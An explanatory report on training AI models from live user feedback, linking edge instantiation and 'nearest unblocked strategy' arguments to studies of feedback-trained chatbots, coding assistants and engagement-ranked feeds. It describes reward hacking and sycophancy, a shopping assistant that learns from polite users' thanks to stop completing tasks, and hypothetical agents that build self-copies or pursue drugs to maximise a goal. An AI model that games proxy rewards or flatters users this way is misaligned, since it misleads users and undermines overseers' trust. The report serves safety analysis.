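# Continual training on user feedback: when the optimizer acts on real-world outcomes

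## Sandbox training, live training and the worry about extreme solutions

Continual training on user feedback means updating an AI model after its release with data from its use. A developer releases a chatbot, coding assistant or recommendation system, records how people respond to it, and uses those records to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Users give some of this deployment feedback deliberately, for example by pressing a thumbs-up button. The developer infers some from behaviour, such as a programmer keeping a suggested edit or a customer coming back the next day.

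Unlike continual training on user feedback, most AI training is offline. Developers train the model on fixed collections of text, on the judgements of paid raters, or in a sandbox, a simulated or isolated environment that they can reset after every attempt. Nothing the model does during this training reaches the public. This difference is relevant to an old worry in AI safety called edge instantiation. The worry is that a system which pushes hard on an imperfectly stated goal will find a solution that fits the goal as stated but that nobody wanted.

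### Training before release

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly at each position to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by writing the rest of an imaginary forum thread instead of an answer.

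The later stages, together called post-training, turn this base model into a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that the company post-trains ChatGPT first with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then with reinforcement learning using reward signals from several sources. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same calculations as pre-training but applies them to examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning needs no example replies. The model produces its own, each reply gets a score called the reward signal, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, a rule that maps each situation (here, the conversation so far) to probabilities over responses.

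For some tasks a program can compute the score, for example by running tests on code, but no program can check whether advice was good, so developers build a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns to give each reply a number *r* such that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Developers can then use the reward model to score millions of replies that no human has read.

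Reward models and thumbs-up ratings are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designers want. The designers want replies that are accurate and leave the user better off, while a thumbs-up records that the user was pleased when they pressed the button. The two usually agree, but they differ when a false or flattering answer pleases the user more than a true one. Reward hacking is when a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Sycophancy is when a model agrees with or flatters users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the users' interests.

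How much such gaps matter depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point. The standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, it is the sum over all possible replies *y* of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the starting policy and π is the trained one, measured in nats. Suppose the starting model praises a user's essay in one reply out of ten and criticises it in the other nine. Training it to do each half the time produces a divergence of 0.51 nats, and training it to always praise the essay produces 2.3 nats. Making a one-in-a-million reply certain produces 13.8 nats, so a large divergence may mean that training has reached behaviour the original model almost never produced. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training to discourage large departures from the starting policy.

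### One chatbot on three schedules

Suppose a chatbot's training gives each reply 1 point for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. When users show it a flawed business plan, replies that praise the plan get somewhat more thumbs-up than replies that point out the flaw.

Suppose the developer collects ratings from paid testers, trains on them, and then releases a model whose weights never change again. If training made the chatbot overpraise, it continues to do so at the same rate after release. Users' button presses are logged but don't change the weights, so every user gets the same model that was examined before release.

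Suppose the developer now collects the public's button presses for three months, trains a new version on them, tests it and releases it in place of the old one. The ratings come from real people with real business plans, but they are for replies that the old version wrote, so each version helps to produce its successor's training data. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT on roughly this schedule. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year after the model's launch in May 2024, each with new post-training. The company often tests many small changes separately, combines them into a single model and evaluates that model for launch. OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which explains an update so flattering that the company withdrew it, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a training signal.

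The shortest intervals between model updates are a few hours. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab to predict a programmer's next edit, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to put a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) in front of users and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) gives a cycle of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. On that schedule, a thumbs-up given to a flattering reply in the morning has helped to train the version that answers in the afternoon. A year of uninterrupted five-hour cycles would yield about 1,750 versions, compared with GPT-4o's five major updates.

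Fast updates are useful technically because they keep the data on-policy, meaning that the version being trained is the one that produced the data. Composer learned mainly in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues observe that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs it. Models that imitate users exist, but they introduce errors that training on real users avoids.

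Even with a five-hour cycle, Composer does not learn inside each conversation, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from those interactions, converts them into reward signals, computes one adjustment to all the weights, runs the new version through a set of evaluations and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. A chatbot that recalls a user's name from last week has normally retrieved a stored note, with no change to its weights. Most of what is called live training is therefore retraining in batches, and people usually decide whether to release each new version. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves every Composer checkpoint. In September 2025, Jain called Cursor's schedule unusual. He said most other providers of language models trained on static datasets or used paid labelers, and gave users a new model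 only in a named release every few months.

Continual training means repeatedly updating a model on data from its own use, at intervals from minutes to months. Online learning is the fastest form, in which each interaction or small batch soon changes the model.

### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia-style entry on AI alignment last edited in March 2016, is the classic statement of the worry about extreme solutions. It concerns utility functions, which are rules that score every possible outcome. Yudkowsky hypothesizes that for most utility functions people might write down or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the solution space and looks to humans like a "weird extreme".

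His main example starts from a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem, to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. The system would learn to recognise smiles from pictures, and pursuing smiles was supposed to lead to human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system with that goal would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The goal rewards the number of smiling faces regardless of their size, and a fixed amount of matter yields more faces if each one is smaller. The best plan under that goal is therefore to make the smallest possible objects that still count as smiley faces, which have nothing to do with happy people.

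Ambiguity alone would not produce this result. If "smile" covered a wide range of things and the machine picked one at random, the pick might be odd, but it would not lean in a particular direction, as maximization does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, optimization "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Yudkowsky's example is a system that maximizes human safety and drives human freedom to zero.

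The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the thumbs-up chatbot. Suppose a reply has room for ten sentences, and each sentence of praise adds three percentage points to the chance of a thumbs-up, while each sentence of useful criticism adds two. The best-scoring reply is ten sentences of praise, because any sentence of criticism takes the place of praise that would have added more. A little training might move the typical reply from five sentences of praise to six, which looks harmless. The all-praise reply appears only if training continues until the score is as high as it can be.

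The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that Russell's claim is not obviously true in general. The claim is likely to hold when a system maximizes a variable, because this pushes the variable to values that would not occur naturally. It might not hold when the variable only needs to reach some plausible value, so a goal of "enough" rather than "as much as possible" might be safe.

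Yudkowsky's entry gives a reason not to rely on that. An agent scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise. The agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, and so its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999, by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. Accepting any plan with an expected score above 0.999 does not rule out that plan, since it also meets the threshold. A single optimizing step anywhere in the agent's planning, even one that minimizes its own use of disk space, could lead it to choose that plan. The reward for a thumbs-up is also binary. No single reply can earn more than 1, and training raises the probability of earning it.

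### Patches and the nearest unblocked strategy

Designers who foresee a bad extreme solution naturally try to forbid it. In the cauldron story, they foresee the flood and instruct the agent to move no more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent builds smaller agents, moving less than 50 kilograms in the process, and these build others that flood the room. With the ban in place, the best-scoring plan is a different extreme rather than the ordinary plan of filling the cauldron with four buckets of water and stopping.

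Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, describes this pattern as a loop. A system with utility function U settles on an undesirable optimum X. The programmers add a penalty P that covers X, and the system's behaviour looks acceptable again. Then the system becomes more capable and gains new options, and the optimum moves to X′, which is as similar to X as P allows. In the entry's example, the goal is human happiness. The system at first tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, but it plans to give people heroin once it is capable enough to consider it. A penalty on heroin leads it to cocaine, and a penalty on all known drugs leads it to research an unlisted one. After further penalties, it turns to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. When that is blocked too, it goes back to helping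 with the garbage and all seems well, until it is too capable for its programmers to edit and can alter human brains directly.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that a forbidden behaviour probably appeared because it earned a high reward, so a plan that differs from it only slightly will often earn nearly as much. If the chatbot's developer caps praise at three sentences per reply, the other seven sentences go to whatever earns the next-highest reward, perhaps agreeing with the user's opinions.

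Arbital lists three preconditions for the pattern: the system must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who bans the centre square can check every other square. Chess is far richer but fails the third, because winning is exactly defined and so nobody has to keep patching the program's criterion for a good position.

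A commenter on the entry, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, doubted that anyone would build such a system. He thought a design of the form "maximize X, with penalties for the bad cases" looked hopeless from the start, and he expected reasonable developers to avoid maximizing any explicitly defined goal. The reply was a bet that even "approval agents", systems built around human approval, would turn out to maximize something once someone worked out their design in detail.

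Both entries are about advanced agents, which search a larger space of plans than people can. Yudkowsky says the problem is much less severe for weaker systems. He considers this part of the danger because a weak system has only ordinary ways to make people smile, so its developers may conclude from its good behaviour that the goal was sound.

### The question that live training raises

Offline training seems to remove much of this worry. While a model learns in a sandbox or from recorded data, the search for higher reward involves only simulated or recorded outcomes, and an absurd solution leaves the developer with a failed run. People then inspect the finished model before anyone outside the company depends on it, and they can decline to release it. Continual training on deployment feedback changes both conditions. The reward now depends on how real people react, and they encounter any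 fault before it shows up in the data. Does this kind of training make edge instantiation a practical concern again, and if so, at what speed of updating and under how much optimization pressure?

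## How user behaviour becomes a change in the model's weights

One cycle of continual training on user feedback has eight steps. The developer logs an interaction, chooses a feedback signal, assigns it to a particular response, turns it into a reward or a training example, updates the weights, evaluates the new version, releases that version to some users and collects new data from its interactions. Mistakes in the early steps become part of what the model learns.

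### From an interaction to a reward

A useful log entry holds the conversation so far, the response, the version of the model that wrote it, and what the user did next. Some training methods also need the probability that this version gave to the response, to correct for differences between it and the version being trained.

Even a complete log covers only what the system did. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which deals with assistants that offer help unasked, calls this problem selective feedback. The log contains a rejection when the user turns down a poor suggestion, but nothing when the assistant stays silent although the user needed help. Training on acceptances therefore favours moments when a suggestion is easy to accept and may overlook people who would have benefited from one.

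The developer next decides which behaviour to count. A thumbs-up is the simplest choice, but it comes only from users who notice the button, understand it and bother to press it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback and found that the forms were often hard to find and used unclear terms. If users who rate differ from those who don't, training on ratings gives everyone a model fitted to the raters.

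A thumbs-up is easy to assign to a response because it belongs to the reply above it. A customer who returns the next day is harder to interpret, since they may have liked any of yesterday's twenty replies or may just have more work to do. Edits that users keep fall between these cases in difficulty. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy suggests code for a gap in a file, and *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's software works out what the user wanted there. The software records the code immediately before and after the gap and tracks the file as the user types. When the user moves to another file or changes either of those two blocks, the software treats the code now between them as the right answer. This works over minutes or hours, but the team expects that on projects lasting days or weeks it will be hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the final code.

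The extracted code usually runs well past the original gap, so a second language model cuts it down to the length of one suggestion. Another check removes samples with syntax errors or hard-coded passwords. The team also includes one sample in which the right answer is to suggest nothing for every ten ordinary samples. The developers chose this ratio because a higher share made CodeBuddy too reluctant to suggest anything.

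Turning written feedback into a single reward score also loses information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one response that is correct but redundant and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need different improvements. The paper's method instead trains the model with the written feedback as part of its input, then asks it for the kind of response that earns praise. A response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times the chance that it would draw praise. The method keeps more of what users wrote, but a flattering reply that draws more praise still becomes more probable.

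### What each signal records

| Signal | Frequency | Main sources of error | Distance from what the user would endorse later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | Only when a user chooses to act | Unrepresentative raters; one button for accuracy, tone and length | Moderate to large: it records approval at the moment of pressing |
| Reaction in words, such as thanks | Common in conversation, but often vague | Politeness, sarcasm, silence | Small if the user can check the result, large if not |
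| Follow-up message | Whenever the conversation continues | Changes of topic; several requests in one message | Often small for corrections; larger when the user asks for something unwise |
| Kept edit | Very high in coding tools | Temporary fixes; edits made for other reasons | Small for code the user must maintain, except for hidden faults |
| Return visit | Available for every user, after a delay | Habit, price, workload, other features | Large: people return to products they would rather use less |

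The distances in the last column are inferences from what each kind of behaviour can reveal. How often the behaviour occurs is easier to measure. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each generated an average of 273 requests a day. That gave more than 2.7 million chances a day to see what a programmer kept.

Users' verbal reactions are also plentiful, but they are hard to interpret. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model to interpret them, using labels from a larger model. The larger model labelled about half of the reactions in one set of real conversations as unclear. It also generated some examples of polite dissatisfaction, but later labelled half of them as approval.

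### Turning the signal into new weights

CodeBuddy uses the simplest kind of update, supervised fine-tuning. The user has in effect written the correct answer, so training makes the kept code more probable given the code around the gap. Dong and colleagues report that over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of all code that came from the model from 35.2% to 38.3%. Users outside the company accepted 25.01% of suggestions from the version trained on static data and 37.55% from the version trained on kept code.

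These are the company's own figures, and the monthly ones compare different points in time while the team was also improving its filters. The paper calls its measures "un-gamifiable", which is too strong. An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by showing only its highest-confidence suggestions, but this probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the model's share of all code also rose.

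A chatbot user seldom writes out the answer they wanted, so the developer has to work from judgements. One way is to fit a reward model to individual ratings. Let *b* be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*. Training minimises the average of

−[b ln σ(r) + (1 − b) ln(1 − σ(r))], where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^−r)

so that σ(r) comes to predict the chance of a thumbs-up. Unlike the comparisons that paid raters make, this needs only one response per prompt. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π with the highest expected value of r minus the usual penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the known solution to this problem: the new probability of a response is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

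Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan in 10% of its replies and criticises it in the rest, and the reward model scores praise 0.1 higher than criticism. With β at 0.1, the best policy under this objective praises the plan 23% of the time. With β at 0.02, it does so 94% of the time. Continual training can also reach 94% in smaller steps if the developer repeats the update with β at 0.1 five times, measuring the divergence from the latest version each time, and the reward gap stays the same.

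Ethayarajh and colleagues' own method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), does without a reward model. Its name refers to two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. For each logged response, the algorithm computes ρ = ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which measures how much more probable the response has become during training. It compares ρ with a reference point z₀, an estimate of the KL divergence between the two policies. The training then raises the average of these values:

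- for a response labelled good, λ_D × σ(β(ρ − z₀))
- for a response labelled bad, λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − ρ))

The training objective improves as the model makes good responses more probable relative to the reference point and bad ones less probable, and β controls how soon this improvement levels off. The curve σ is flat at both ends, so an example has almost no effect if the model has already learned it thoroughly or if the example strongly conflicts with what the model has learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this protects the model from mislabelled feedback but can also prevent it from learning correct examples that are difficult.

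The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, which are likely in live feedback. In one test, the team discarded 90% of the good examples, leaving ten bad ones for each good one, and set λ_D to 13.33. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model still did better than one trained on complete pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that needs two responses to compare. Across models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded DPO. The training data came from existing datasets, mostly pairs that the team split into separate good and bad examples, so nobody was reacting to the model as it changed.

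Self-distillation from hindsight uses the follow-up message and needs no rating at all. In an example from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains that they had asked for yes or no only. The algorithm now puts the complaint into the model's input alongside the original question. For each token of the old reply, it computes

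A = ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely, with the complaint removed from the input. "Yes" remains a likely start, while the superfluous words after it become less likely. On average, this pulls the ordinary model toward the model that has seen the complaint. If the user had moved on to an unrelated sum, A would have been close to zero and the weights would hardly have changed.

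The team trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automated judge compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its accuracy at following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The conversations came from a set that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping roughly 3% of the original collection. When trained on an unfiltered sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7%, but did slightly worse on the hard prompts.

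Older GPT models had written the replies in those conversations, so this part of the study tested the update on user responses to other models. The team used simulated users to test whether the model could learn from responses to its own replies. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the updated model beat its original version over 85% of the time. When the team reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

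Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward. It would therefore train the model toward whatever the user wants, whether flattery or accuracy. They acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behaviour.

### Which feedback should last

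A request that makes sense in one conversation can do harm if training turns it into a general habit. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each follow-up message into components and sort them by their relation to the original task. A "Fix" is a requirement that every valid answer must meet, such as a factual correction. A "Spec" is a requirement that only some valid answers meet, such as using a kitchen analogy to explain the idea. "Null" covers everything that gives no reliable direction for improvement, including a request for an unrelated poem.

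Only a Fix changes the model's default behaviour. The team trains it into one adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The team trains a second adapter on the Specs. Given the task and the finished answer, this adapter either leaves the answer alone or recommends a refinement. Null components lead to no positive update.

When Qwen3-8B sorted the components of feedback from real conversations, it labelled 19.4% as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Nulls. By this count, fewer than one in five justified a change to what the model does for everyone. The proportions include the model's sorting mistakes.

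On MemoryBench, a test of learning from past feedback, the selective method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.17 to 55.85, while ordinary hindsight self-distillation raised it to 49.56. With the larger Ministral3-14B, the selective method raised the score from 49.81 to 53.22, while ordinary self-distillation lowered it to 48.69. Training Fixes and Specs into the same adapter raised Ministral3-14B's score to only 51.05, which supports using separate adapters.

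MemoryBench's users are simulated, and they typically give better feedback than real users do. Another language model judged whether feedback was relevant, specific, diagnostic and actionable. It found feedback that met all four conditions for 97.0% of the MemoryBench tasks, but for only 50.4% of the tasks from real conversations. After training on the real conversations, the larger model's win rate against the logged replies rose by only about one percentage point. Results from simulated users probably overstate how much the same method would gain from real users' feedback.

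### When the changed model collects the next data

After an update, the developer evaluates the new version and may release it to a fraction of users first. The new version's behaviour then determines what the next log contains. Most studies stop after one or two rounds of this loop, but Kongsilp followed it for much longer. In his main experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model worked as a shopping assistant in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and every night the software trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

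When the judge knew the true outcome, the assistant's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the assistant judged its own work and could see the user's comments, its score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and averaged 5 after a year.

Kongsilp then used a separate model with fixed weights as the judge, and showed it only the request and the user's reaction. He tested it with simulated users who were sometimes polite about failure. One wanted loafers under $60. The assistant bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this the top score with 92% confidence. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the assistant had trained on one to three such cases. In those runs, the assistant largely stopped buying, its further attempts failed too, and failed attempts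 made up 96% to 100% of everything it learned from.

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by runs with a perfect judge. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though the judge let few failures through. Clear verdicts were scarce, and the few examples they provided, though mostly correct, were not enough to maintain the skill.

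Interpreting users' reactions more accurately cannot help when users don't know what happened. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database that the assistant was supposed to change. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. The same limit applies to a thumbs-up for medical or financial advice whose effects appear months later.

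Across 97 two-week runs in the store, the share of failures among the training examples correlated at −0.81 with the final score. However, the models were very small and the skill was narrow. The assistant completed a purchase in 19% of the test tasks before training and in 99% after training with the perfect judge, while the quality of what it bought hardly changed. In the runs that collapsed, the assistant had mostly just stopped completing purchases, and a larger model trained on more varied data might be less likely to collapse.

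Repeated updates can work well when the feedback is accurate. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models write down lessons from their own logs, then trained them to act as if those lessons were in their input. The updated models then collected new logs for the next round. Performance improved over successive rounds in two text games. The feedback in a game accurately shows whether a move hit a wall or reached the goal, whereas a shopper might give inaccurate feedback to be polite.

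### Products, and memory without training

Of the systems in the 2026 studies above, only CodeBuddy has results from a live product. The results for KTO, hindsight self-distillation and sorting feedback come from recorded conversations or simulated users. They show that these updates are feasible, but not that a public chatbot uses them. OpenAI, Cursor and Meta have also trained on live feedback.

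Many products that seem to learn from their users store notes instead of updating the model's weights. Claude's memory of past chats works this way, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer. *Learning on the Job* (2026) takes the same approach with agents that handle tasks for customers. After each task, the agent receives feedback that can be as little as one bit, right or wrong, and anything it learns goes into its memory while its weights stay frozen.

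A stored note can be specific to one user, and a developer can delete it. A weight update, by contrast, affects everyone who uses that version of the model, and no single entry in it corresponds to the feedback that caused it. However, memory is not always the more effective option. In Li and colleagues' MemoryBench comparison, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.17 without memory and between 43.01 and 47.46 with four memory systems.

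## Recommender systems trained on engagement

Recommender systems choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see online, and they learned from live users long before chatbots did. Most train on engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments, reshares and time spent watching. Because billions of people use social media feeds, researchers have studied the effects of these feeds at a larger scale than any chatbot study.

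However, a feed has less freedom than a chatbot, because it can only pick from posts that people have already written, while a chatbot can compose any reply. Even a ranker that maximizes engagement perfectly can't show anything more engaging than the posts people have published.

### How a feed ranks posts

On 20 January 2026, the social network X published the code behind its main feed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the documentation from X, a neural network first predicts the probability that the user will like, reply to, repost or click on each candidate post. The software then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

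score = Σ weight × P(action)

The feed shows the highest-scoring posts and logs what the user does with them. Those logs become training data for the next version of the network.

Twitter, as X was then called, published an earlier version of its code in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of that code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 75 for a reply that the tweet's author engages with and −369 for a report of abuse. With these weights, a 1% chance of a report lowers a tweet's score about as much as a 27% chance of a reply raises it.

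The weights matter a great deal. Suppose a like is worth 1 point, and the platform is deciding whether a comment should be worth 5 or 30.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| An explanation of a new tax | 20% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 4% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

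Raising the comment weight reverses the order, although no user has changed their behaviour. The formula also gives an angry comment the same weight as a friendly one. After the change, the platform collects many more reactions to insults and fewer to holiday photos, so the next version of the network learns more about which insults draw comments.

The data from this loop shapes a feed more than the learning algorithm does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

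### Updates within minutes

Some platforms retrain their predictors continuously. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. One data stream carries the features of each request, such as who the user is and what the system showed them, and another carries the user's actions. A program matches the two streams to produce training examples. It keeps older features on disk because a shopper may take days to decide whether to buy something. Training machines adjust the model as new examples arrive, then copy the changes to the machines that serve users.

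The models are usually several terabytes, so ByteDance doesn't copy everything each time. Most of a model is embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual users and items. Only a small share of these change in a short period, and ByteDance copies the changed ones every few minutes or faster. It copies the neural network's shared weights, which change more slowly, once a day.

Liu and colleagues tested how update frequency affects a model's predictions, using a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks. They trained the model on the first five days and updated it during the last two. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Without updates, the model scored about 79.4%. Updating it every five hours raised this to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78% and every half hour to 79.80%. Five-hour updates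 therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from half-hour updates.

ByteDance also ran an A/B test on a production advertising model, randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing the results. Continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. The improvement was far larger than on the public data, and the paper doesn't explain the difference or state how out of date the batch-trained model was. Both tests measured how accurately the model predicted clicks, which is weak evidence of whether users benefited from what they saw.

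### From the next click to the whole session

The rankers described so far learn to predict reactions, and people choose the weights that turn those predictions into a ranking. Reinforcement learning trains the choice of item directly, and it can also count rewards that come later. The usual objective is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the first recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Imagine that one video would hold a user for five minutes before they leave, while another would hold them for three minutes and lead to a second video that they watch for four. A system that considers only the first video prefers the five-minute option. With γ at 0.9, a system that considers the session gives the other option 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 points and prefers it. Over longer periods, such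 a system could also gain by changing what users like, a possibility that has its own theoretical literature.

YouTube tested this kind of reinforcement learning on its users. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2018) describes a recommender trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a recommendation more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. The training data came from earlier versions of the recommender, which had shown some videos far more often than others. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues weighted each logged recommendation by the new policy's probability of making it divided by the old policy's. If the new policy would recommend a video 20% of the time and the old one did so 5% of the time, the example gets a weight of four.

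*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains one of the YouTube team's simulations. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, but the old policy shows the worst item most often and the best item least often. Without the correction, the new policy favours the items worth 5 and 6 and shows the best one less than 5% of the time, whereas with the correction it finds the best item.

That success creates a different problem, because YouTube shows several videos at once. In another simulation, one item was worth 10, the next 9 and the rest 1. The standard correction put almost all the probability on the first item, although the second was nearly as good. A version designed for showing two items split the probability roughly 60 to 40 between the best two. YouTube tested its improvements in successive live experiments, using each new version as the baseline for the next, so the reported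 gains should not be added up, according to the survey.

Learning from whole sessions makes off-policy correction less stable. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains entirely on recorded sessions and multiplies the ratios of new to old policy probabilities across several steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, the product is 1,024. A few unusual sessions can then dominate training, a problem that on-policy data avoids.

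### Facebook's search for a better proxy

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, found that the company was also worried about a decline in comments, likes and reshares. Facebook's internal points system for measuring success gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

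By the company's measures, the change partly worked. Time on Facebook fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy and users found it more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had become worse.

Internal researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares had amplified angry voices, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and political parties also adapted to the change. One Polish party estimated that it had led them to increase the proportion of their posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

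The researchers traced part of the problem to a component called "downstream MSI", which promoted posts that were likely to attract comments and reshares as they passed from person to person. In early tests, reducing its influence on civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to a staff memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, which Facebook had introduced as a sign of users' well-being.

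The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and what its managers decided, but they don't establish how much the change affected users' attitudes. The researchers took up a complaint about divisive content from BuzzFeed, which had lost traffic after the change and had an interest in reversing it. Facebook replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed.

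### What Twitter users said they wanted

A feed may contain angry posts because the ranking promotes them or because the user chose to follow angry people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter to separate these causes. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, which appeared in random order.

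The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt somewhat worse about their opponents afterwards. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms want people to return, but readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety as well as more happiness.

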